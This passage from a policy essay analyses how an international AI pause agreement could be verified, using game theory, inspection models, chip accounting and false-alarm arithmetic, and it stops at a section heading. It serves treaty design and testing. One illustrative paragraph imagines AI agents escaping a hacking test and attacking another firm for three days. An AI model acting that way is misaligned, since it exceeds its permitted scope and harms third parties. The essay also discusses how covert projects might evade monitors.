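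This looks like an argument against Plan A, which would publish research and count everyone's chips. But in this model the best score always wins, and real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, for how reliably a lead in performance wins the race. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

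e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' performances. With a lead of 0.1, state 1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50.

Making capabilities public now has two opposing effects. Rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. Which effect dominates depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause harm too, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Carelessness in either country's laboratories could presumably cause such harm.

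Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. Soviet missiles, however, were secret. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about their numbers, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases are illustrations, not tests of the model, and they are better evidence of how fast the Americans built than of any safety they gave up.

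Judging by the models, the first exchange of chip registers under an agreement could be dangerous. If the registers show the United States and China almost level, and both governments think a small lead will decide the race, each has a reason to abandon caution. If the registers show a wide gap, the follower may accept a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one such deal, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, whether such a deal works depends on the size of the gap. A wargame designer could give some pairs of teams registers that show a narrow gap and other pairs registers that show a wide one.

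### Inspectors with a limited number of visits

None of these race models includes an inspector. Game theorists began studying inspectors during the Cold War, when *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed how an inspector who can't check everything should use a fixed number of inspections. The inspector might be checking weapons coming off an assembly line, or earth tremors that could be nuclear tests.

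The smallest version of his game has two months, one inspection and a party that wants to cheat once. The inspector gains 1 for catching the party cheating, loses 1 for missing it and gets 0 if the party complies, while the party's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the party can cheat in the other. Under the solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector should come in the first month with a probability of one third. Cheating in that month then succeeds two times out of three, for an average gain of one third. Waiting gives the party the same average gain, because a third of the time the inspector has already used the visit and the party can cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise it stays honest and gets 0.

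The same formula applies to the MIRI draft's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections. Suppose a country wants to cheat in one of the year's 52 weeks, and any inspection that week would expose it. The inspector should then visit in the first week with 36 per cent probability. If successful cheating is worth 1 to the country and exposure is worth −1, the country still gains 0.27 on average. A heavier penalty shrinks that gain but can't eliminate it while there are more weeks than visits, because the country can count the visits and wait until none are left.

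In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler found a partial remedy, which is for the inspector to commit in advance to its inspection probabilities. Von Stengel explains that if a detected violation would leave both sides worse off than compliance, the inspected party then behaves legally as long as the inspector has inspections left. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified* (1996), develops the idea. It starts from the fact that inspected parties nearly always comply in practice, which simpler models leave out.

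Inspections protect the agreement only until the year's allowance runs out. Under the MIRI draft, a country that had admitted its twentieth inspection in October would know that no more could come before the new year. Satellites and routine monitoring would still operate, and the drafters could also keep countries from knowing how many visits remain by having a lottery decide whether each one counts toward the allowance.

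Avenhaus and Canty also studied inspections in which it matters how soon cheating is detected. Late detection may be of little use in an AI agreement, because the cheater could already have used its new system. Gan's model combines this concern about timing with the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much monitoring the agreement needs

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, measured in findings per month. (In the race model, *m* stood for decisiveness.) If the follower accepts, each country gives up 27 × *m* for the monitoring, then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, evidence of cheating arrives at a random time, at an average rate of *m* per month. The compliant country can act on it only within a response window of *w* months. If the evidence arrives in time, the compliant country restarts its own programme, and both race and get 1.0.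 Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6.

The threat to restart is credible, because a compliant country that has caught its rival would rather race for 1.0 than wait for 0.6. The chance that no evidence arrives within the window is e^(−*mw*). Compliance therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

(The cost of monitoring drops out, since both countries have paid it either way.) Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, and taking logarithms gives the deterrence bound:

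*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

The follower's window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the parties need at least 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, evidence takes an average of 31 months to arrive and has a 32 per cent chance of arriving within 12 months.

Even such weak monitoring can deter cheating because a failed attempt loses more than a successful one gains. A successful breakout yields 0.7 more than cooperation, while getting caught in time yields 1.5 less. With a 68 per cent chance of success and a 32 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected gain and expected loss are both about 0.48. The cheat breaks even, so slightly better monitoring makes compliance the better choice.

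Deterring a breakout is different from stopping one, though. If a government cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued the outcomes differently, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many as deterrence requires.

The countries wouldn't pay for that. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so the most monitoring it will accept is the participation bound:

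*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

Even at this maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would go undetected for 12 months about 51 per cent of the time. That risk could be acceptable to governments that only want to make cheating unprofitable, but not to those that share the MIRI team's fear of even one superintelligence.

### Why the agreement has a clock

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than the countries will pay. The lower and upper bounds on monitoring are equal when 0.383 / *w* = 0.0556, so the critical window, *w*, is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

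The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up if it advanced in secret while the leader stayed paused. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, or knowledge it picks up from the leader. There is less left to pick up as the gap closes, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own slower research. Gan simply assumes 12 months for the leader's window.

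That time shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. Capabilities stay frozen, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles research capacity, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins two years into the pause therefore starts with four times the research capacity of one that begins on the first day.

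| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed for deterrence | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, adequate monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.80, leaving 0.70, which is less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would refuse. The leader is still as far ahead as when it signed, so players who see only the capability gap will miss the change. A designer should also tell them how fast each side could catch up.

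### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions mostly one at a time. The table shows the last month in which the agreement can still hold.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
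| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Safety research helps by making the pause less dangerous. In a separate simulation of a 36-month pause, Gan finds that matching the follower's safety work to the leader's cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32 per cent. He applies the same cut to the game's assumed risk, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The extension is viable only if verifying the safety work adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

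Giving the follower as much compute as the leader has the opposite effect. The follower still starts six months behind, but it no longer depends on diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would buy. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin. The equal-compute result is a problem for Plan A, in which companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, because more equal rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

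With cheaper monitoring, the agreement is still holding when the period covered by the game ends, so the figure for that case is simply the end of the period. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, and the catch-up time would keep falling throughout. That decline depends on growth in research capacity, however, so a firm cap on the number of chips would remove its main cause. This gives negotiators another reason to stop the chip stock from growing during a pause, besides Davidson's worry that a larger stock would fuel a later race.

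### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The result of month 18.9 depends on Gan's inputs, and modest changes to them can rule out the agreement entirely. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 12.5 months, which is longer than the follower's window on the first day.

Raising the danger can make cheating impossible to deter. A race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in the game, but in Gan's simulation, racing from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that believed the second figure would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research lowers the risk of a race enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can then hold until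 month 10.4. Gan also tries a much safer scenario, in which development at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk. The threat then works from the start, but a pause gains so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

A government that is very frightened of AI will struggle to convince others that it would resume racing to punish a violation. It would need a punishment that doesn't involve building more dangerous AI, such as the sabotage and strikes in the MIRI draft or the destructible data centres in Plan A, although these risk war instead.

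The model's results also depend on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a compliant leader loses its position once the follower matches its frozen capabilities. In his simulation, the follower overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and still reaches AI better than top human experts first. If winning meant only reaching that level first, the follower would gain nothing by breaking out.

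This helps explain why Gan's figures are so much more alarming than the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a covert project with 1.5 per cent of existing chips. The research that Gan's follower does itself is equivalent to using just 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. It catches up in 12 months because most of its progress comes from diffusion and because it only has to draw level. Before a game begins, the designer and the adjudicator, who decides the consequences of the players' moves, need to settle which of these end points applies.

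Gan's game covers a single round of decisions. In a longer relationship, a country that cheats could also lose the benefits of future cooperation, which would make compliance more attractive. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes later inspection games that allow for false alarms and missed violations. If Gan's game allowed for false alarms, one could start a race between two countries that had both complied.

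Finally, Gan's model assumes that each government knows what the other wants and that both can be deterred. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, considers a country that doesn't know whether its partner will always comply, always violate, or comply only if cheating is likely to be detected. Detection deters only the third type, and Weissenberger finds that under some conditions it is best not to verify at all. A wargame designer can relax both of Gan's assumptions by giving each team a secret brief that makes it one of Weissenberger's types.

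### When inspection itself is dangerous

Gan counts monitoring as an expense. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat that expense as negligible and argue that the real obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors learn. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

In one model of arms control, one state may arm and another monitors it. A deal has to let the monitoring state detect cheating without teaching it enough to gain a large military advantage. Admitting inspectors makes cheating easier to detect, but what they learn would also help the monitoring state in a war. If it would help too much, that state will break the deal to exploit its advantage. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions, and then no deal can work, even if both states would save money by disarming.

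Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany weak. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. The cases are large and varied, but the explanation depends on inferring leaders' motives from the historical record.

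The proposed AI agreements contain both kinds of monitoring. Outsiders can spot many large data centres, much as spies could count warships. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would have to question scientists, who may also know military secrets or methods worth stealing. The MIRI draft, which needs both kinds, would probably meet more resistance over its research ban than over its chip limits, though a rival could use even a chip register to choose which buildings to bomb.

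For a rough estimate of this effect in Gan's model, suppose that each country loses 0.3 in security by admitting inspectors, whether or not anyone cheats. The most it would pay for monitoring then falls to 1.2/27, or 0.0444, the critical window rises to 8.6 months, and the agreement lasts about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the loss were above about 0.64, no agreement could begin at Gan's price for monitoring. Above 1.5, the countries wouldn't sign even if monitoring were free.

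### What players have to supply

Even when all of Gan's conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Suppose both countries have signed and have just enough monitoring on the first day, but one expects the other to cheat. If the suspicious country pauses, it has a 32 per cent chance of detecting the cheating in time and getting 1.0, and a 68 per cent chance of getting 0.6. That averages 0.73, less than the 1.0 it gets by racing from the start. Monitoring makes a mutual pause possible, but each side will pause only if it is fairly confident that the other will.

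Unlike the equations, a wargame can show what builds or destroys that confidence, at least among its players. A designer could give several pairs of teams the same payoffs and monitoring, and vary only what happens before the first secret decision. Some pairs might receive a clean inspection report, while others might face a week's delay in opening a site to inspectors. If the delay pushed many more teams into racing, the drafters would know that the first inspection needs especially clear rules.

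Players can also replace some of Gan's assumptions. Each team should privately rank the four outcomes before the first move and again after a year of the pause. If a team ranks waiting above racing, its threat to restart is empty, whatever it tells its opponent. Real governments also have options between waiting and restarting, such as requesting another inspection, imposing sanctions or sabotaging a data centre. The rules should allow these, because a team that rejects a full restart might still choose one.

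The easiest assumption to measure is the time a government takes to act. In Gan's main example, the compliant country restarts as soon as it receives evidence. In a game, the team playing its cabinet has to decide whether it believes the evidence, consult allies and order companies back to work. The adjudicator can record how many weeks of game time pass before the team gives the order. In Gan's model, a two-month delay moves the agreement's last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

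## Testing whether cheating would be noticed in time

Gan's calculation represents monitoring with one number, the rate at which true findings arrive. In practice, several steps come between a secret act and the response to it. A party does something in secret, and some trace of it reaches the other side. Analysts decide what the trace means and who is responsible. Leaders then choose a response, which takes time to carry out. A test of an agreement has to time all these steps, because together they must fit inside the response window.

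### From hidden activity to response

The table follows an imaginary covert project that begins on the day an agreement takes effect. The dates are invented for illustration.

| Step | What happens | Month | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | A project starts training on undeclared chips | 0 | |
| Signal | A supplier's employee reports equipment going to an unregistered site | 4 | Nobody reports it, or the report sits in a queue |
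| Interpretation | Analysts conclude that the site probably holds AI chips | 6 | An ordinary data centre looks much the same from outside |
| Attribution | They conclude that the host government knew | 7 | A company may have acted alone |
| Decision | The cabinet orders its own companies to restart | 8 | Ministers want more proof |
| Response | Training resumes | 9 | Staff and chips are busy with other work |

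The actual delay is nine months, though a tester who stopped timing at the first signal would record four. Nine months is shorter than the 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up at the start of a pause, but longer than the 8.6 months it needs a year later.

Attribution, or working out who is responsible for a violation, is easy to overlook. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest handling it by requiring parties to report violations. A cloud company should notice misuse of its own chips before a foreign inspector does, and a government should notice what its companies are doing. A party that reports a violation promptly is therefore probably innocent, while one that stays silent is probably complicit.

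That inference is sound only if innocent parties notice in time. For example, a company's AI agents might break out of a test of their hacking ability and attack another firm for three days. The victim might announce the attack on the fifth day, and the company might not work out until the ninth that its own agents were responsible, even though the evidence was on its own systems. A five-day reporting deadline would make this company look complicit when it was only slow to notice.

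Nine days is short compared with a response window of several months, and a long training project would leave more traces than a three-day intrusion, though people would also be working to hide them. The imagined case would also be hard for an inspector to catch, because the agents were running in a test that the company had approved. An inspector who counted the chips and confirmed that the declared job was running would find nothing wrong.

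### What each layer can miss

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Those actions might include how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much computing power it used. Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did any declared data centre also do undeclared work? Are there undeclared data centres?

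A party that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of three kinds and 40 per cent of a fourth, their chance of catching a party that chooses sensibly is about 40 per cent, and money spent on improving detection of the first three kinds would be largely wasted.

| Layer | What it can establish | What it can miss |
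|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Declared chips match sales records and stay at their sites | Chips that left the records before the agreement began |
| Detection of undeclared data centres | A site's power use, heat or deliveries look suspicious | Sites that resemble something else, and work spread across many small sites |
| Checks on declared workloads | A data centre's chip-hours match the jobs it declared | Forbidden work that resembles permitted work, or is small enough to fall within the margin of error |
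| Whistleblowers and interviews | Someone inside reveals a violation | A small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not depend on the host's cooperation | Whatever the host's security services protect well |

**Chip accounting.** In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chips that report their own location would spare the host visits from inspectors, but they need better protection against tampering.

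The hardest part is probably the first count of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred from what is known to account for undetected smuggling. China could declare these chips when it signed an agreement. But American analysts would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against, so they could not tell a complete list from one that was half a million short.

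How much this uncertainty matters depends on how many chips exist when the agreement starts. An uncertainty of 1.3 million is more than half of China's stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's figures put at roughly two million, but under 1 per cent of the 200 million H100-equivalents that exist by the start of 2029 in Plan A's scenario. This helps explain the confident estimates from Plan A's side, such as the one in Rodriguez and Cox's summary that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres. Even so, 1 per cent of the scenario's total would be 2 million H100-equivalents.

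Satellites can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre, and grid operators know who draws a lot of power. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or other heavy computing. Size is also becoming a less reliable guide. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several holding perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

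Under a declared-workload scheme, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors re-run a sample in a facility that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The margin of error can be very small. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, reaching the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of them would still leave enough for a run above the threshold.

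Baker and colleagues accept that devices attached outside the chips will be imprecise, and that these devices suit an agreement that can tolerate some undeclared computing. Plan A might be such an agreement, since it assumes that a small hidden project would be slow. The limits in the MIRI draft are too low to allow this tolerance, at least in large data centres.

Much of the equipment also has to be invented. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Alexander is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, he writes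 that monitoring technology for the plan's data centres would take one to two years. He may be thinking of simpler devices than chip meters, and he discloses that he has recommended grants to groups building monitoring devices. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, so time is likely to be a tighter constraint than money.

Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, and their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a year is then 95 per cent if 300 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a covert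 project could need fewer people, so whistleblowing and interviews may become less likely to expose violations just as the systems become more dangerous.

**National intelligence.** Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. An intelligence service can investigate without the suspect's permission, but it may refuse to say how it learned of a violation, and other parties then have to take the accusation on trust.

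Several layers that are weak individually can be strong together. If six layers each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, their combined chance is 88 per cent. If they all depend on the same few leaks, the combined chance might be hardly better than 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent and outline a defence against every form of evasion they identified. They also say that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested, so a trial should check the claim of independence early.

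### How far a covert project would get

Plan A's scenario includes a branch in which China attempts a covert project to build AGI. A reader quotes its conclusion in the comments on the AI Futures Project's list of open problems. To win, the project must stay undetected and progress fast enough, and the team puts the chance of both at "less than 10%". It concludes that China would not think the attempt worthwhile.

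The two conditions are hard to meet together because a larger project moves faster but is easier to detect. If each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of both would therefore be less than the 9 per cent expected if they were independent. The branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the covert project has roughly a two-hundredth of the open projects' research computing.

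The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power for research, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio applied to the next tenfold cut, a covert project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower, with an interval of 12 to 64. An intelligence explosion that would take six months at full scale would then take the covert project 18 years, with a range of 6 to 32.

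Plan A needs about ten years. On the central estimate, the covert project finishes far too late to matter, but at the low end of the interval it finishes before Plan A does. With a two-hundredth of the computing power, even the low end is about nine years. That leaves little room for error in the assumed number of hidden chips.

The ratio also leaves out what the covert project learns from everyone else, including from research published under Plan A. To limit this, legal projects would advance mainly by adding chips, while regulators hold back better algorithms. The Plan A team's list of open problems includes how to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would be useless to a small hidden team. It also includes how to better limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The team writes that its members had different intuitions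 about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The reader who quoted the estimate objected that China could sign, keep a hidden project going, and gain even if the project failed, because slowing America could be a goal in itself. The reader therefore thought the scenario much more likely than 10 per cent.

The 10 per cent is the chance that a covert project succeeds, whereas the objection is about how likely China is to attempt one. The reader is partly right about that. China benefits from a slower America by signing, whether or not it cheats, and that benefit is a reason to cheat only if China would lose little by getting caught. If exposure merely restarted the race that China would have been in anyway, a 10 per cent chance of winning might well justify a hidden project. The project would be much harder to justify if China stood to lose its new data centres. Plan A's case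 against covert projects therefore depends on whether anyone would carry out the punishment, which depends on how far they could trust the evidence.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is cheating in a given year. Monitoring raises an alarm 60 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating, and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. If an alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is about 39 per cent.

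In 1,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 50 and set off the alarm in 30 of them. It would be honest in the other 950, and the alarm would sound in 47.5 of those. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

30 / (30 + 47.5) = 0.39, or 39 per cent.

Most alarms are false, even though the system is twelve times as likely to raise an alarm when a party cheats as when it is honest. This is because honest years are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The table varies one factor at a time.

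| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Prior chance of cheating is 1% | 11% |
| Prior chance of cheating is 30% | 84% |
| Monitoring detects 90% of cheating | 49% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 76% |
| Two independent layers both sound | 88% |

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching more cheats, so drafters with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on second looks at suspicious sites than on more satellites. A government's prior estimate of the chance of cheating matters just as much. From the same intelligence, and with no errors in reasoning, a trusting government could put that chance at 11 per cent and a suspicious one at 84 per cent. If the reader is right that China has good reason to try a covert project, the higher prior makes more sense for Washington.

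False alarms are hard to avoid over a long agreement. An honest party watched by this system for ten years has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one. With two honest parties, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 64 per cent. An agreement that could not survive a false alarm would probably not last as long as Plan A requires.

The inputs are also largely unknown. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from its power use. Classifiers that sort computing jobs using measurements such as power and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to mislead them. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed training runs from false alarms, and the calculation needs both rates.

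Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side can ask for an explanation, investigate a particular point, demand closer monitoring in one place, ask the host to pause a group of chips, and finally impose a partial penalty. The early steps take little effort, and each is a further test, since an honest host can usually clear up a misunderstanding. But each also uses up part of the response window. In the imaginary timetable above, two extra months of questions would take the total from nine months to eleven.

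### Threatening to destroy data centres on uncertain evidence

Plan A relies on the threat to destroy data centres to keep the agreement from collapsing, since a collapse would restart the race with far more chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that how much worse this would be than never signing depends on how dangerous the original race was. People who think extinction is almost certain lose little by risking a collapse, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and expects shortages of computing power to prevent a sudden takeoff, would be accepting a much more dangerous world if the threat failed to hold the agreement together.

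A government that strikes after an alarm with a 39 per cent chance of being real will be attacking an honest partner in about three cases out of five, and it should expect to lose its own new data centres in return. It may well wait for confirmation, and a rival planning to cheat can anticipate that. If the government acts only when two independent layers agree, 88 per cent of its strikes will be justified, but it will catch only 36 per cent of cheats, down from 60. A single layer that detected 60 per cent of cheating would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.35 per cent for its alarms to be 90 per cent likely to be real.

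Greater fear of AI makes this worse. Suppose a government thinks stopping a covert project is worth 50 times what it would lose by striking. It should then strike whenever the chance of cheating is above 2 per cent. In the example, the chance is 2.2 per cent after a year without an alarm, so this government would have a reason to attack even then, and its partner, knowing this, would have a reason to attack first. A real government would consider many other things, and a strike might fail, but the direction of the effect is worrying for an agreement that governments join out of fear.

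In the discussion below *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic of the AI Futures Project's plan compares this with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect incoming missiles and bombers, so each side knows that the other would see an attack, and knows that the other knows it. For AI, the critic writes, the equivalent warning would come from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who had concluded that somebody might have launched. Leaders would then start to expect strikes for other reasons. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might trigger mutual destruction to gain ground on its rival, and an unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason.

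Radar and other missile-warning systems are a little less reliable than the comparison suggests. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live computers. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. They could do this because they had a separate, fast way to check whether missiles were coming, and because that question had a definite answer. With AI, the second check might be an inspection that takes weeks, and experts could disagree about what the inspectors had found. However, a covert AI project probably takes months or years, while a missile arrives within about half an hour. Governments would therefore have time to ask questions, provided that the agreement set out whom to ask and how soon they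 must answer.

The threat to destroy data centres also works better against open cheating than covert cheating. If a party expelled the inspectors and began racing in its declared data centres, everyone would see it, and destroying those data centres would stop it. But a covert project would run elsewhere. A strike on the declared data centres would punish the government behind the project but leave the hidden chips working, and they would be a larger share of the chips that remained. Drafters could reserve the destruction of data centres for open racing and write separate responses to suspected covert projects, starting with inspections and partial penalties. In the scenario, lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets eventually make the parties confident that no covert project exists. Until such tools work, the parties would have to rely mostly on the separate responses.

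### Rehearsing inspections

Arms-control negotiators have often tried out inspections before relying on them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention held trial inspections at chemical plants, and Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites. The British trials helped develop "managed access", under which a host lets inspectors in but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention says a host may do this by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and asking the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random.

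An AI agreement could not copy the list unchanged, because a chemical inspector can do without the host's computers, but a data centre inspector is there to examine them. Someone would have to work out which screens, logs and cables an operator may hide and what it must offer instead.

In 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead, which no treaty yet required. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state taking a warhead apart, and Britain played a non-nuclear state sending inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. Scientists from the two countries had also jointly developed an "information barrier", a device that takes a sensitive radiation measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The host had to trust that the device would not leak the warhead's design, and the inspectors had to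 trust that it would not give a false pass.

The parallel with AI is close, because the mutually trusted data centre that re-runs declared jobs would also have to take in secrets and give out little more than a verdict. In warhead inspections, seals and cameras can show that the object leaving a room is the one that went in, but not that it was a real warhead. Re-running a declared job has a similar limitation, because it can confirm that the job produces the declared model, but not that the data centre that originally ran it did nothing else.

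Mock inspections of data centres could use commercial sites, with a host team and a visiting team at each. The organisers would plant a violation at some sites, such as chips missing from the register or a computing job that differs from its declaration, and keep the others fully compliant. The inspectors would not know which kind they were visiting. The compliant sites would allow the exercise to measure false alarms, which the calculation above shows matter at least as much as detection.

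The organisers would record how many planted violations the inspectors found, how often they accused a compliant host, and how long they took from the request for a visit to a signed finding. Two teams could inspect the same site separately to show how much the findings depend on who makes them. The MIRI draft gives a host 24 hours to open a site, and the trial could also test whether four hours' notice would change what inspectors find.

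Tests should also measure what inspectors learn by accident. After each visit, the inspectors could write down everything they had inferred about the host's models, customers and security, and the host's engineers could mark how much was right. Coe and Vaynman argue that states reject inspectors for fear of what they will learn. If they are right, the result of this test could decide whether a government signs.

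Trials can expose a badly written procedure after a few inspections, but measuring rare errors takes many more. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the organisers would need 59 inspections of compliant sites with no false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 0.35 per cent needed for a 90 per cent reliable alarm, they would need about 850. Governments are unlikely to pay for that many, so a threat to destroy data centres would rely on an error rate that nobody had measured.

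## Playing the agreement with people

Trial inspections can measure how often an alarm is false, but they can't show how a cabinet would respond to an alarm with a 39 per cent chance of being real. Testing that requires a game with players who must make decisions, opponents who can surprise them, and rules under which the agreement could either hold or fail. The rules are the hard part, because many design choices that look harmless determine the result before play begins.

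### Choices that can settle the result

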